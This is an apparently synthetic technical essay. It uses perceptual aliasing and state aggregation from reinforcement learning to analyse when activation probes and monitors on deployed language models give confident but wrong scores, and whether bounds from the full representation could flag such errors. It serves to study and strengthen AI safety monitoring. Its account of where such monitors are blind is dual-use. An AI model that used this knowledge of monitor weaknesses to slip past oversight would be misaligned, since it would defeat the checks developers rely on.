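# When low-dimensional monitors of learned models are confidently wrong, and whether confidence bounds from the full representation can flag it

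## What a low-dimensional monitor reads, and what perceptual aliasing is

A low-dimensional monitor reduces a detailed description of a system to one or a few numbers and bases a warning or a decision on those numbers alone. A smoke alarm, for example, measures the density of particles in the air, and burnt toast and a burning sofa can produce the same measurement. The *full space* is the complete description available, and a *projection* is any map from it to fewer numbers. In machine learning, the full space may be all the features that describe a robot's situation, or the many thousands of numbers that a language model computes while processing a prompt.

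Situations that differ in the full space can look identical after a projection, so a monitor that reads only the projection must give them the same answer. This is often harmless, but it causes errors when the situations call for different answers. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, call this *perceptual aliasing* and have studied it since about 1990. It is a newer question whether the monitors that developers now attach to large language models have the same problem.

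### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the *agent*, the program that learns, is in some *state* and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and a flat battery gives a reward of -3, because someone then has to rescue the robot.

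A rule for choosing actions is a *policy*. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value.

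The agent usually has to estimate them. One simple method is to keep a separate average of the total rewards that followed each action in each state. These averages converge to the true Q-values as the number of visits grows without limit. The guarantee requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future, a condition the textbook calls the Markov property.

### State aggregation and perceptual aliasing

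Most large tasks have too many states to keep a separate average for each. *State aggregation* treats several states as one, using a many-to-one map φ that assigns each state s to an abstract state φ(s). *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) studies an agent that observes only φ(s), while the environment continues to move between the original states. In the simplified problem, the reward for an action in an abstract state is a weighted average of the action's rewards in the original states grouped into it. When the agent learns from its own experience, the weights depend on how often it took the action in each of those states. The can-collecting robot is a mild case of aggregation, since the example merges a real battery's many charge levels into two.

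Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, examined how such merging affects learning. They wanted an agent to register only the few objects relevant to its task. Their simulated block-stacking agent has two markers it can place on objects, and its entire input is 20 bits, most of which describe the marked objects. Two different piles of blocks produce the same 20 bits if the markers rest on similar parts of them. Whitehead and Ballard used the term "perceptual aliasing" for any such overlap between the world and the agent's internal representation, including the reverse case, in which one pile produces several different inputs as the markers move.

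*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) used the term more narrowly, for cases where situations that look the same in the agent's immediate input require different responses. In Chrisman's example, a robot can see only forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, and the view ahead is the same either way. Whitehead and Ballard themselves remarked that aliasing in their broader sense "can be a blessing or a curse". The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about monitors, because every projection merges something, and much of what it merges is irrelevant detail.

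Whitehead and Ballard's main example shows that what counts as a different response is less obvious than the charger example suggests. Take a row of states, s₀ to s₆, with a goal at the right-hand end that gives a reward of 5,000. Moving right is always best. With a discount factor of 0.8, s₅ is two steps from the goal and has a value of 4,000, while s₂ is five steps away and has a value of 2,048. Suppose the agent's input is the same in s₂ and s₅. This can cause harm even though the best action is the same in both states.

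The agent cannot keep the best policy. Its single estimate for the merged pair, s₂ and s₅, falls between their two true values. Because s₄ leads into s₅, the agent learns a value for s₄ that is one discount step lower than the merged estimate. In s₃, which lies between s₂ and s₄, the agent therefore has a higher estimate for going back than for going forward. It learns to return to s₂, which is still five steps from the goal. As the policy deteriorates, the agent reaches s₅ less often, the inflated estimate falls, the policy recovers, and the cycle repeats. The merged states have the same best action, but the difference in that action's Q-value is enough to destabilize a method that learns from Q-values.

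### Too few samples and merged situations

A *confidence interval* is a range computed from data to contain the true value with a stated probability, under certain assumptions. It narrows with more data. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of about 0.14 either side of the average after 100 observations, and about 0.014 after 10,000. *Exploiting generalization in the subspaces for faster model-based learning* (Hashemzadeh, Hosseini and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2017) builds on such intervals in MoBLeS, an algorithm that weighs estimates from a few features against estimates from the full state.

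An estimate can be wrong because it rests on too few samples. For example, five trials might all succeed by luck. More trials correct this error, and the width of the confidence interval roughly indicates how large the remaining error might be.

An estimate can also be wrong because it combines situations with different true values, and more trials do not correct this error. Suppose the charger is behind Chrisman's robot half the time, and backing up earns 1 when it is there and 0 when it is not. The robot's average for backing up settles near 0.5. After 10,000 trials the interval runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.51, although the true value is 0 or 1 on every occasion. The interval is correct for the average over all situations that share this forward view, but it is misleading about the one the robot is in. Another 10,000 trials would only narrow it around the same average.

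Information that separates the situations helps. In *Resolving Perceptual Aliasing In The Presence Of Noisy Sensors*, Brafman and Shani tested agents in mazes where the sensors register only the walls next to the agent, so several places look alike. They ran each method for 50,000 steps and measured the average reward over the last 5,000. With perfectly accurate sensors, a standard learning method that used only the current reading earned 0.32 in the first maze and 0.23 in the second. The same method earned 1.53 in both when it could also use the previous reading. Since the number of steps was the same, the gain came from the previous reading, which let the agent distinguish places that look alike from the current reading alone.

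### Activations, probes and monitors

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a list of activations for each token, often several thousand long. A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

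p = σ(w · x + b)

In this formula, x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples and leave the network unchanged.

Probes began as a research tool. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers first used them to locate concepts inside language-processing models, and later applied them to vision models and reinforcement-learning agents. A probe's high accuracy shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also stresses this limit.

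An *activation monitor* is a probe or similar reader that developers run on a deployed model to raise an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest version, the probe averages the weighted sum over all the tokens of a prompt, and the system intervenes if the average exceeds a threshold. The paper's findings informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models.

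A monitor can be nonlinear. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. The network still outputs a single number after each token, so it too is a projection in the sense used here.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since the monitored model has already computed the activations they read. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as classifiers built from full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Alfano and colleagues' monitor, running on one additional processor, slowed the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful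 passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports a smaller, preliminary test in which a linear probe with 5,377 parameters detected harmful requests better than much larger language models, though the larger models had not been tuned for the task.

Linear probes are also comparatively easy to interpret, since their weights define a single direction in activation space for the concept. And because a probe has so few weights to fit, it can often be trained on little data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), simple probes trained only on synthetic conversations reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real ones. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Not all monitors are trained on little data, though,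 and Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages to train theirs. In reinforcement learning, merging states also reduces the data an agent needs, because the agent can apply what it learned in one merged state to all the others.

### The two questions

Probes may share the failure of aggregated states. All the inputs that receive the same score form a *level set*, and a monitor that has only the score must treat them alike. If some are harmful and others harmless, the score can at best reflect the mixture, much as the robot's 0.5 did.

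*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. These false alarms are only weak evidence of aliasing, because a badly placed threshold could also cause them, and the same study found that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another.

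The other question is whether a bound computed from the full space can reveal the failure when it happens. For Chrisman's robot it could not, because none of the robot's sensors registers the charger, so there is no fuller description to check. In MoBLeS, the features that a projection drops can still be checked. Probes seem closer to MoBLeS, because the activations that a probe reduces to one score can still be read. However, it remains to be shown that those activations contain the missing distinction in a form that a bound could detect.

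Neither answer follows from the reinforcement-learning results alone. The two literatures developed separately, one around simulated robots and piles of blocks and the other around language models about 25 years later, and they can use similar terms for different things. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses "perfect aliasing" to mean that two candidate labels agree on every training example, so the fit cannot determine which one the probe has learned. This makes the meaning of a probe's score ambiguous, whereas perceptual aliasing means that different inputs receive the same score.

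Probes also differ from these agents in substantive ways. An agent with a table of states returns to the same state many times and can count its visits, but a list of several thousand activations will hardly ever recur exactly, so a confidence interval for it can't be based on counts. In MoBLeS, the features that a projection drops are fixed before learning, whereas a probe's weights are fitted to separate the labelled classes. A probe will therefore probably preserve the distinctions that mattered in its training data, and be most at risk of error on inputs where other distinctions matter. An ordinary probe also learns from fixed labels and not from its own earlier scores, so the cycling in Whitehead and Ballard's row of states has no obvious counterpart, although the averaging that triggered it may well have one.

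## How merged states produce estimates that are confident and wrong

Two states and one action are enough to show how averaging over merged states goes wrong. Call the states A and B, and suppose that a projection drops the only feature that separates them. The action pays either 1 or 0. In A it pays 1 nine times in ten, so its true mean reward there is 0.9. In B it pays 1 one time in ten, for a mean of 0.1. The agent makes 1,000 visits to the merged state, 900 of them to A and 100 to B, and keeps a single average, which comes out close to

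(900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.82

### The pooled confidence interval

Hoeffding's inequality turns this average into a confidence interval. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form for sums of bounded independent variables. For the average m of n independent rewards between 0 and 1, with expected value μ, it becomes

P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.1 gives a 90% interval with half-width ε = √(ln 20 / 2n). With 1,000 visits, ε is about 0.039 and the interval is [0.78, 0.86]. This interval excludes the action's true value in A, which is 0.9, and its true value in B, which is 0.1, more than eighteen half-widths below the estimate.

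Hoeffding's inequality still holds for a mixture of rewards from A and B, because it requires the rewards to be independent but, as Starre and colleagues note, doesn't require them to come from the same distribution. Here μ is the average of the expected rewards over all the visits, which is 0.82, and the interval contains it. As with Chrisman's robot, the interval is correct for the average but not for the state the agent is in.

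More data makes this error worse. The table assumes that nine visits in ten are to A and that the average is exactly 0.82.

| Visits | Half-width | 90% interval | Contains A's value (0.9)? | Contains B's value (0.1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.70 to 0.94 | yes | no |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.78 to 0.86 | no | no |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.81 to 0.83 | no | no |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.816 to 0.824 | no | no |

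After 100 visits, the interval contains the current state's true value on nine visits out of ten. This coverage happens to match the nominal 90%, but every miss occurs in state B. After 1,000 visits, the interval does not contain the true value on any visit.

The agent can't discover the problem by comparing its predictions with the rewards it receives, because the errors cancel. Rewards in A exceed the estimate by 0.08 on average, which adds up to 72 over 900 visits, and rewards in B fall short by 0.72 on average, which adds up to 72 over 100 visits. The agent can't detect the problem from the spread of the rewards either if A and B come up in random order, because the pooled rewards then look exactly like those of a single state that gives a reward of 1 on 82% of visits. Rewards of exactly 0.9 and 0.1 would be easier to diagnose because they would form two visible clusters. With rewards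 of 1 and 0, the agent needs more information, such as the dropped feature, which would let it compute an interval for each state.

Merging is still often worthwhile when data are scarce. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) surveys several analyses that split an agent's error into a part due to limited data and a part due to merging. Coarser merging reduces the error from limited data but usually increases the error from merging. For B, the error from merging is 0.72 in every row of the table.

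### What the pooled estimate converges to

The figure of 0.82 depends on how often the agent visits each state as well as on the rewards. If a fraction w of the visits are to A, the pooled average tends to 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w). A policy that visits A and B equally often gives 0.5, and one that visits B nine times in ten gives 0.18, even though the action's value in each state is unchanged.

In 1994 Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved a general version of this result for Q-learning. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. The proof assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy while learning, that this policy sometimes tries every action in every state, and that the agent keeps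 returning to all the states. Under these conditions, and with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the estimates converge to the solution of

Q(X, a) = Σₛ P(s | X, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_X′ P(X′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(X′, a′)]

Here X is a merged state and s runs over the original states inside it. Among the times the agent takes action a in X, the weight P(s | X, a) is the long-run fraction in which the true state is s. The bracket contains the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the possible next merged states X′. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the formula gives 0.82 for A and B.

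In *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation* (1995), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan extended the result to groupings in which a state can belong partly to several clusters. Ordinary merging is the special case in which each state belongs to one cluster. They point out that the limit depends on the policy the agent follows while learning, unlike when each state has its own table entry. With separate entries, a policy that rarely visits B slows learning about B but does not change the value the agent eventually learns.

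A policy change can therefore make a pooled interval wrong even about the average under the current policy. Suppose that after its first 1,000 visits, the agent starts reaching A and B equally often. After another 1,000 visits, it has been to A 1,400 times and to B 600 times. The pooled average is about 0.66, with a half-width of 0.027, so the interval is roughly [0.63, 0.69]. This interval describes only the mixture of visits so far, and it excludes the old limit of 0.82, the new limit of 0.5, and the true values in both states.

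According to the survey by Starre and colleagues, an agent can learn an accurate model of the merged problem in the limit if its policy stays fixed or if the merged states behave identically. If the policy depends on the estimates, the values that the estimates approach may keep changing, as happened in Whitehead and Ballard's row of states. An agent with a fixed policy usually learns more slowly, though, because it can't change its behaviour to explore.

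### Errors beyond the merged states

States that the agent can tell apart may also get wrong values if they lead to merged ones, as s₄ did in Whitehead and Ballard's example. The 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues gives an example with six states, two of which look alike to the agent. Two other states, which the agent can tell apart, each lead into this pair with no immediate reward. One of them always leads to the member of the pair that gives a reward of 2 at the next step, and the other does not. A method that learns only from the next step's estimate gives both the same value, because both appear to lead to the same state. Averaging the complete sequence of rewards that follows each state would give them different values, at least in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal.

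An internal consistency check would miss such errors. A common check computes the *Bellman error*, the difference between a state's estimated value and the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Singh and colleagues (1995) show that learning on clusters of states reaches a solution with no Bellman error between clusters, although the error between the original states is generally not zero. They also adjusted the clusters to reduce this hidden error in randomly generated problems with 20 states. The error fell as the clusters adapted, and less of it remained when they used more clusters.

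Merging states can severely reduce the reward an agent earns. In another example from the 1994 paper, two states look alike and the agent has two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves it where it is. The rewarded action is different in the two states. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that can't, and always takes the same action, earns at best 1 on the first step and −1 on every step after that, for a total of −8.

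Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. This holds because R can be arbitrarily large. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, as in the example of A and B, the loss is bounded, but the agent can still receive the worst possible reward on every step except the first.

### Dependence between samples

So far the intervals have assumed independent samples, meaning that the outcome of one visit carries no information about the outcome of the next. Merging can also break this assumption. Starre and colleagues show this with four states and one action. The agent cannot tell states 1 and 2 apart, but it can recognize states 3 and 4. State 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.6 and to state 4 with probability 0.4. For state 2, these probabilities are reversed. State 3 always leads back to state 1, and state 4 always leads back to state 2.

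The agent starts in state 1 and records where it goes each time it leaves the merged pair. The first record is 3 with probability 0.6. For the second record there are two possibilities to add up, because the agent may have returned to state 1 or to state 2:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the two records were independent, both would be 3 with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first move to state 3 always returns the agent to state 1, where the chance of moving to 3 is again 0.6. The paper and Starre's doctoral thesis, *Lost in abstraction* (2025), which has a later version of the analysis, both misprint 0.312 as 0.321, but this does not affect the conclusion.

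The difference between 0.312 and 0.36 is modest, but the same arrangement can produce much stronger dependence. If 0.6 and 0.4 are replaced with 0.99 and 0.01, the agent makes about 100 visits in a row to state 1, then about 100 to state 2, and so on. In the long run half of its moves go to state 3, but by the standard formula for correlated samples, 1,000 records give an estimate of that fraction only about as precise as ten independent records would. An interval for the long-run fraction would need to be about ten times as wide as one that treats the 1,000 records as independent.

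Dependence can also help, because an agent that remembers whether it came from state 3 or state 4 knows exactly which of the merged states it is in. Brafman and Shani's agents benefited from remembering their previous sensor reading in the same way.

Samples can be dependent even when the agent sees the full state. If the agent returns to a state soon after leaving it, the return is evidence about where the earlier visit led. Starre explains that this dependence is harmless because bounds for independent samples still apply, as Strehl and Littman had proved. Their proof, however, requires every sample to come from the same distribution. Samples from different distributions are also harmless if they are independent. Samples from merged states can be both dependent and differently distributed, and neither argument covers that combination.

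The counterexample disproves an assumption behind the earlier guarantees, but it does not show that the algorithms perform badly. The published version of the analysis, *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning from Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2023), similarly says that existing results do not carry over directly unless the analysis accounts for the dependence.

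### A bound for dependent samples

Starre and colleagues repair the guarantee by comparing each outcome with what was expected in the state the agent was really in. The agent cannot compute this difference, since it does not observe the state, but the proof requires only that the difference exists. Given everything that happened earlier, its expected value is zero, whichever of the merged states the agent has reached. A sequence of bounded quantities with this property is a *martingale difference sequence*. Azuma's inequality limits the sum of such a sequence without requiring independence. If no term is larger than b in absolute value, then

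P(Z₁ + … + Zₙ > t) ≤ exp(−t² / 2b²n)

The proof applies this to the agent's model of where an action leads. Its measure of error adds up, over all possible next merged states, the absolute difference between the frequency the agent recorded and the visit-weighted probability. This total equals the largest value obtainable by giving each difference a plus or minus sign and summing. For any one choice of signs, each visit contributes a term no larger than 2, so Azuma's inequality gives a failure probability of at most exp(−Nε²/8) after N visits. There are 2^|S| ways to choose the signs, where |S| is the number of merged states, and adding up their failure probabilities gives

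P(error > ε) ≤ 2^|S| exp(−Nε²/8)

The four-state example has three merged states in this sense: the pair, state 3 and state 4. This formula requires 3,506 visits to keep the error below 0.1 with 90% probability, while the corresponding bound for independent samples, (2^|S| − 2) exp(−Nε²/2), requires 819. The guarantee also assumes that the number of visits is fixed in advance, so an agent that checks its interval after every visit and uses the result to decide when to stop needs a further correction.

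The same method works for rewards. In the case of A and B, a reward never differs from the true mean of its state by more than 1, so a two-sided version of Azuma's inequality gives a half-width of √(2 ln 20 / 1000), or 0.077. The interval becomes [0.743, 0.897], which is twice as wide as before but still excludes both 0.9 and 0.1. A sharper form of the inequality uses the range of each term instead of its largest absolute value and brings the half-width back to 0.039.

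Allowing for dependence weakens the bound so little because the bound concerns the average over the visits the agent actually made. Starre stresses that the weights in this average change at every step, depending on the policy and on chance. There is no single correct set of weights to estimate from the data. In the version of the four-state example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, an agent that has so far visited only state 1 has a visit-weighted probability of 0.99 of moving to state 3. By the bound, its recorded frequency is probably close to 0.99, although the long-run average is 0.5 and the probability from state 2 is 0.01.

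A guarantee about how well the agent will act therefore needs a separate assumption about how much the merged states differ. Starre and colleagues derive one for R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by assuming the maximum reward for any action it has not yet tried often enough. With high probability, the agent's return falls short of the best achievable over a horizon of T steps by at most 2ε + 3g, where

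g = Tη_R + (T(T − 1)/2) η_T |S|

The quantities η_R and η_T limit how much merged states can differ in their rewards and in their probabilities of leading to each group of merged states. More data can reduce ε but not g. For A and B, whose mean rewards differ by 0.8, 3g is at least 2.4T. Rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most T over T steps, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any level of performance.

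## Deciding which distinctions a projection can safely drop

The guarantee for R-MAX depends on how much merged states differ in their rewards and in where they lead. Requiring an exact match in both is often stricter than necessary. But dropping every feature that never changes the best action can fail, even if the agent only has to choose good actions. It fails in Whitehead and Ballard's row of states, where s₂ and s₅ have the same best action. What a projection must preserve depends on how the agent learns and how it uses its estimates.

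### Five kinds of state abstraction

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman classified methods of state aggregation by what the merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes the five kinds and their guarantees. "Planning" here means computing a policy from a known model of the merged problem, and "learning" means Q-learning from experience.

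| What merged states share | Does planning find a best policy? | Does Q-learning find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | yes | yes |
| Q-values under every policy | yes | yes |
| Q-values under the best policy | yes | yes |
| The best action and its value | yes | yes, but the Q-values may never settle |
| The best action only | not always | not always |

Merged states share rewards and transitions if every action has the same expected reward in each of them and the same probability of leading to each group of states. The individual states an action leads to within a group may differ.

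Weaker requirements on a projection let it merge more states. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that has two extra features, a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. The agent can change either feature, but the best policy never does. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour, so a projection that preserves all the Q-values of the best policy must keep the colour, although it can drop the counter. A projection that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both, so its number of states doesn't grow with d, whereas the full problem has on the order of d² states. A projection that preserves only the best action can also drop the agent's row in the grid, but planning with what remains gives a bad policy.

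The second row of the table needs a qualification. Suppose two merged states have the same rewards and transitions, and an action leads from one to state C and from the other to state D, which are also merged. A policy that uses the dropped feature to act well in C and badly in D gives this action two different Q-values. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, therefore proves that values carry over only for policies that act the same way in all merged states. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, prove a related result, that one policy-dependent measure of similarity between states ignores irrelevant noise if the policy ignores it too. This matters for monitors because the monitored system can usually act on features that the monitor drops.

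### Why preserving the best action is not enough

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an example in which merging two states, C and D, misleads the agent about an earlier choice. At the start, one action gives no reward and leads to C, where either action gives 3 and ends the task. The other starting action gives 1 and leads to D, where the better action gives 1 and the worse gives 0. The best totals are therefore 3 through C and 2 through D, so the agent should go to C.

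The better action in D is also a best action in C, so merging C and D preserves a best action. But both opening moves now appear to lead to the same state. Whatever value v the agent assigns to that state, the move to C appears to be worth v and the move to D appears to be worth 1 + v. The agent therefore goes to D and earns 2, and more data will not correct the mistake.

The same failure can occur when the agent maximizes only the immediate reward (γ = 0). Hutter's example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Action α gives 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β gives 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. In both states α gives the higher reward.

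Suppose the agent merges the states and tries each action for a long stretch. Repeating α keeps it in state 0, where it averages 1/6, while repeating β splits its time equally between the two states and averages 1/4. The agent wrongly concludes that β is better, because the two averages come from different mixtures of states. If it chose between α and β at random at every step, it would be in state 1 a quarter of the time, whichever action it took next. The averages would be 0.375 for α and 0.125 for β, so the agent would correctly choose α.

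Merging is safer if the best action also has the same value in all the merged states. Suppose this value is 1 in two merged states, and a second action is worth 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other. The pooled estimate for the second action can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 and may drift as the agent's behaviour changes, but it can never exceed 1, so the agent still picks the best action. This is why the fourth row of the table guarantees good decisions but not stable Q-values.

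Jong and Stone's own solution keeps the full state available. Their agent can hand control to a simpler policy that ignores some features. It uses the full state to learn how well this works, as it would for any other action, so it learns to avoid the simpler policy where ignoring those features hurts performance. They tested the idea on a simulated taxi, where the passenger's destination is irrelevant until the passenger is on board, so whether a feature is safe to drop can depend on the state.

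### Merging states that are only similar

Few states match exactly. The R-MAX guarantee therefore requires only *approximate model similarity*, in which merged states stay within the limits η_R on rewards and η_T on transition probabilities. Suppose both limits equal η and rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that plans with a model of the merged problem and follows the resulting policy in the original one then loses, according to a bound that Starre and colleagues cite, at most

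(2η + 2γ(|S| − 1)η) / (1 − γ)²

Here |S| is again the number of merged states, and the loss is in total discounted reward from any starting state. With γ = 0.9, ten merged states and η = 0.01, the bound is

(0.02 + 0.162) / 0.01 = 18.2

This bound is uninformative because rewards of at most 1 have a discounted total of at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so no policy can lose more than that. With η = 0.001 the bound falls to 1.82, which is informative but still allows a loss of 18% of the maximum.

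The bound grows with |S| because small differences in probability can add up over many groups. It is also very sensitive to how far ahead the agent looks. For the bound to be informative with ten merged states, η has to be below about 0.0055 at γ = 0.9 and below about 0.0005 at γ = 0.99.

The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. Hutter gives an example with four states in two groups, where the agent's actions make no difference. With γ = 0.9, one state in the first group gives a reward of 0.237 and leads back to its own group half the time. The other gives no reward but always leads to the second group, where both states are worth 5.26. These differences cancel, so both states in the first group are worth 4.74. Merging each group into one state therefore leaves every value correct, although the transition probabilities differ by 0.5. With η = 0.5 and two merged states, the bound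 is 190.

A designer can instead limit how much merged states differ in their Q-values under the best policy. Hutter proves that if the difference is at most ε for every action, the loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)², however many merged states there are. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same criterion to decide which human-readable concepts an agent should see. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, extend the approach to merging actions as well as states. In one of their grid worlds, they swap the effects of "up" and "down" in a cell and adjust the rewards so that the cell still has the same Q-values as its mirror image and the two can share an estimate.

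Because this bound does not depend on the number of merged states, Hutter can also limit how many are needed. For any environment, however large, some grouping into at most (3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A| merged states keeps the loss below ε′, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε′ = 1, the limit is nine million merged states.

This result shows only that such a grouping exists, and Hutter acknowledges that constructing it requires the Q-values the agent is trying to learn. The agent could instead search among candidate groupings, but it can't assess a grouping from the merged problem alone, because the equations for that problem have an exact solution even when every state is merged into one. To find out whether a grouping loses anything, the agent has to compare it with a finer one.

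### Right decisions from wrong values

An agent can choose well even when its estimates are badly wrong. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are 20 and 3. The agent assumes that the rewards are 3θ and θ, and learns only the number θ. Fitting the first action exactly requires θ ≈ 6.7, while fitting the second requires θ = 3. However often the agent tries each action, its least-squares estimate lies between these two values, so it always correctly predicts a higher reward for the first action.

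The errors can be larger than the difference between the actions' rewards without changing which action the agent chooses. If the true rewards are 20 and 18, even the best fit is wrong by 8.5 for at least one action, but the fitted θ lies between 6.7 and 18, so the agent again chooses the first action. Banerjee and Gopalan define the *robust observation region* as the set of true rewards for which the fit leads the agent to the better action, however often each action is sampled. They prove that within this region the total shortfall of two standard learning algorithms grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step tends to zero.

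The agent in this example chooses well partly by luck. Any positive θ makes the first action look better, so if the true rewards were 18 and 20, the agent would just as consistently choose the first action, which would be the worse one. It cannot tell from its estimates alone which case it is in. Someone who knows the true rewards can check whether they fall in the robust region, but would have little need for the estimates.

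In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) study a more systematic way to get right decisions from averaged values. They assign each merged state a fixed set of weights over the original states. For every policy in the original problem, they require a policy in the merged problem whose rewards and transitions agree with the originals after weighting. The value of a merged state is then exactly the weighted average of the original values, though this average may be wrong for every individual state, as 0.82 was for A and B.

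Even so, the best policies of the two problems correspond. A policy that is at least as good in every original state is also at least as good in any weighted average of them. The converse holds as long as every original state has positive weight. Zhao and colleagues show that their condition is strictly weaker than requiring the merged problem to reproduce all the original rewards and transitions. When no exact mapping exists, they use the closest fit and bound the resulting error.

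This result mainly helps with planning. When a policy for the merged problem is translated back to the original problem, it may act differently in states that were merged together, so carrying it out can require the full state. A monitor that reads only the projection does not have access to the full state.

### What a monitor must preserve

A monitor estimates a label, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Let x be the full description of an input, φ(x) its projection and y the label, which is 1 for harmful inputs and 0 otherwise. The projection preserves everything relevant to the label if, for every input x,

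P(y = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | φ(x))

This is the *sufficiency condition*, which means that once the projection is known, the rest of the full space carries no further information about the label. Suppose A and B are now two types of prompt that receive the same score, but 90% of A prompts and 10% of B prompts are harmful. The condition fails because knowing a prompt's type would change the probability that it is harmful.

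A projection with only one dimension can satisfy the condition. The true probability P(y = 1 | x) is a single number and satisfies it by definition. A probe's score could in principle do the same, if it rose and fell with that probability. A sufficient projection may still not allow accurate predictions. The view ahead of Chrisman's robot is sufficient relative to the robot's own sensors, since none of them registers the charger, but it leaves the robot with a probability of 0.5.

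An exactly sufficient projection also helps when the mixture of inputs changes. The pooled value for A and B depends on how common each type is, but if all inputs with a given score are equally likely to be harmful, changing their relative frequencies doesn't change the pooled value. This condition must also hold for inputs that were absent from the training data, and the relation between the full description and the label must stay the same.

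How much of this a monitor needs depends on its output. Suppose it only has to decide whether to raise an alarm, and missing a harmful prompt is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An alarm is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/20. The probability is higher than that for both A and B, so a monitor that merges them makes the right decision for both. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2 and the monitor should flag only A. A monitor that gives both types a score of 0.82 would wrongly flag B as well. A projection that is adequate at one threshold can therefore fail when a developer changes the threshold.

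A reported probability has to be right for every threshold, because the person who receives it may apply any of them. All inputs with the same score must therefore have the same probability of being harmful, and the score must equal that probability. This is stricter than *calibration*, which only requires that a fraction p of the inputs scored p are harmful. If nine in ten of the merged prompts are of type A, a score of 0.82 for all of them is calibrated but wrong for each prompt.

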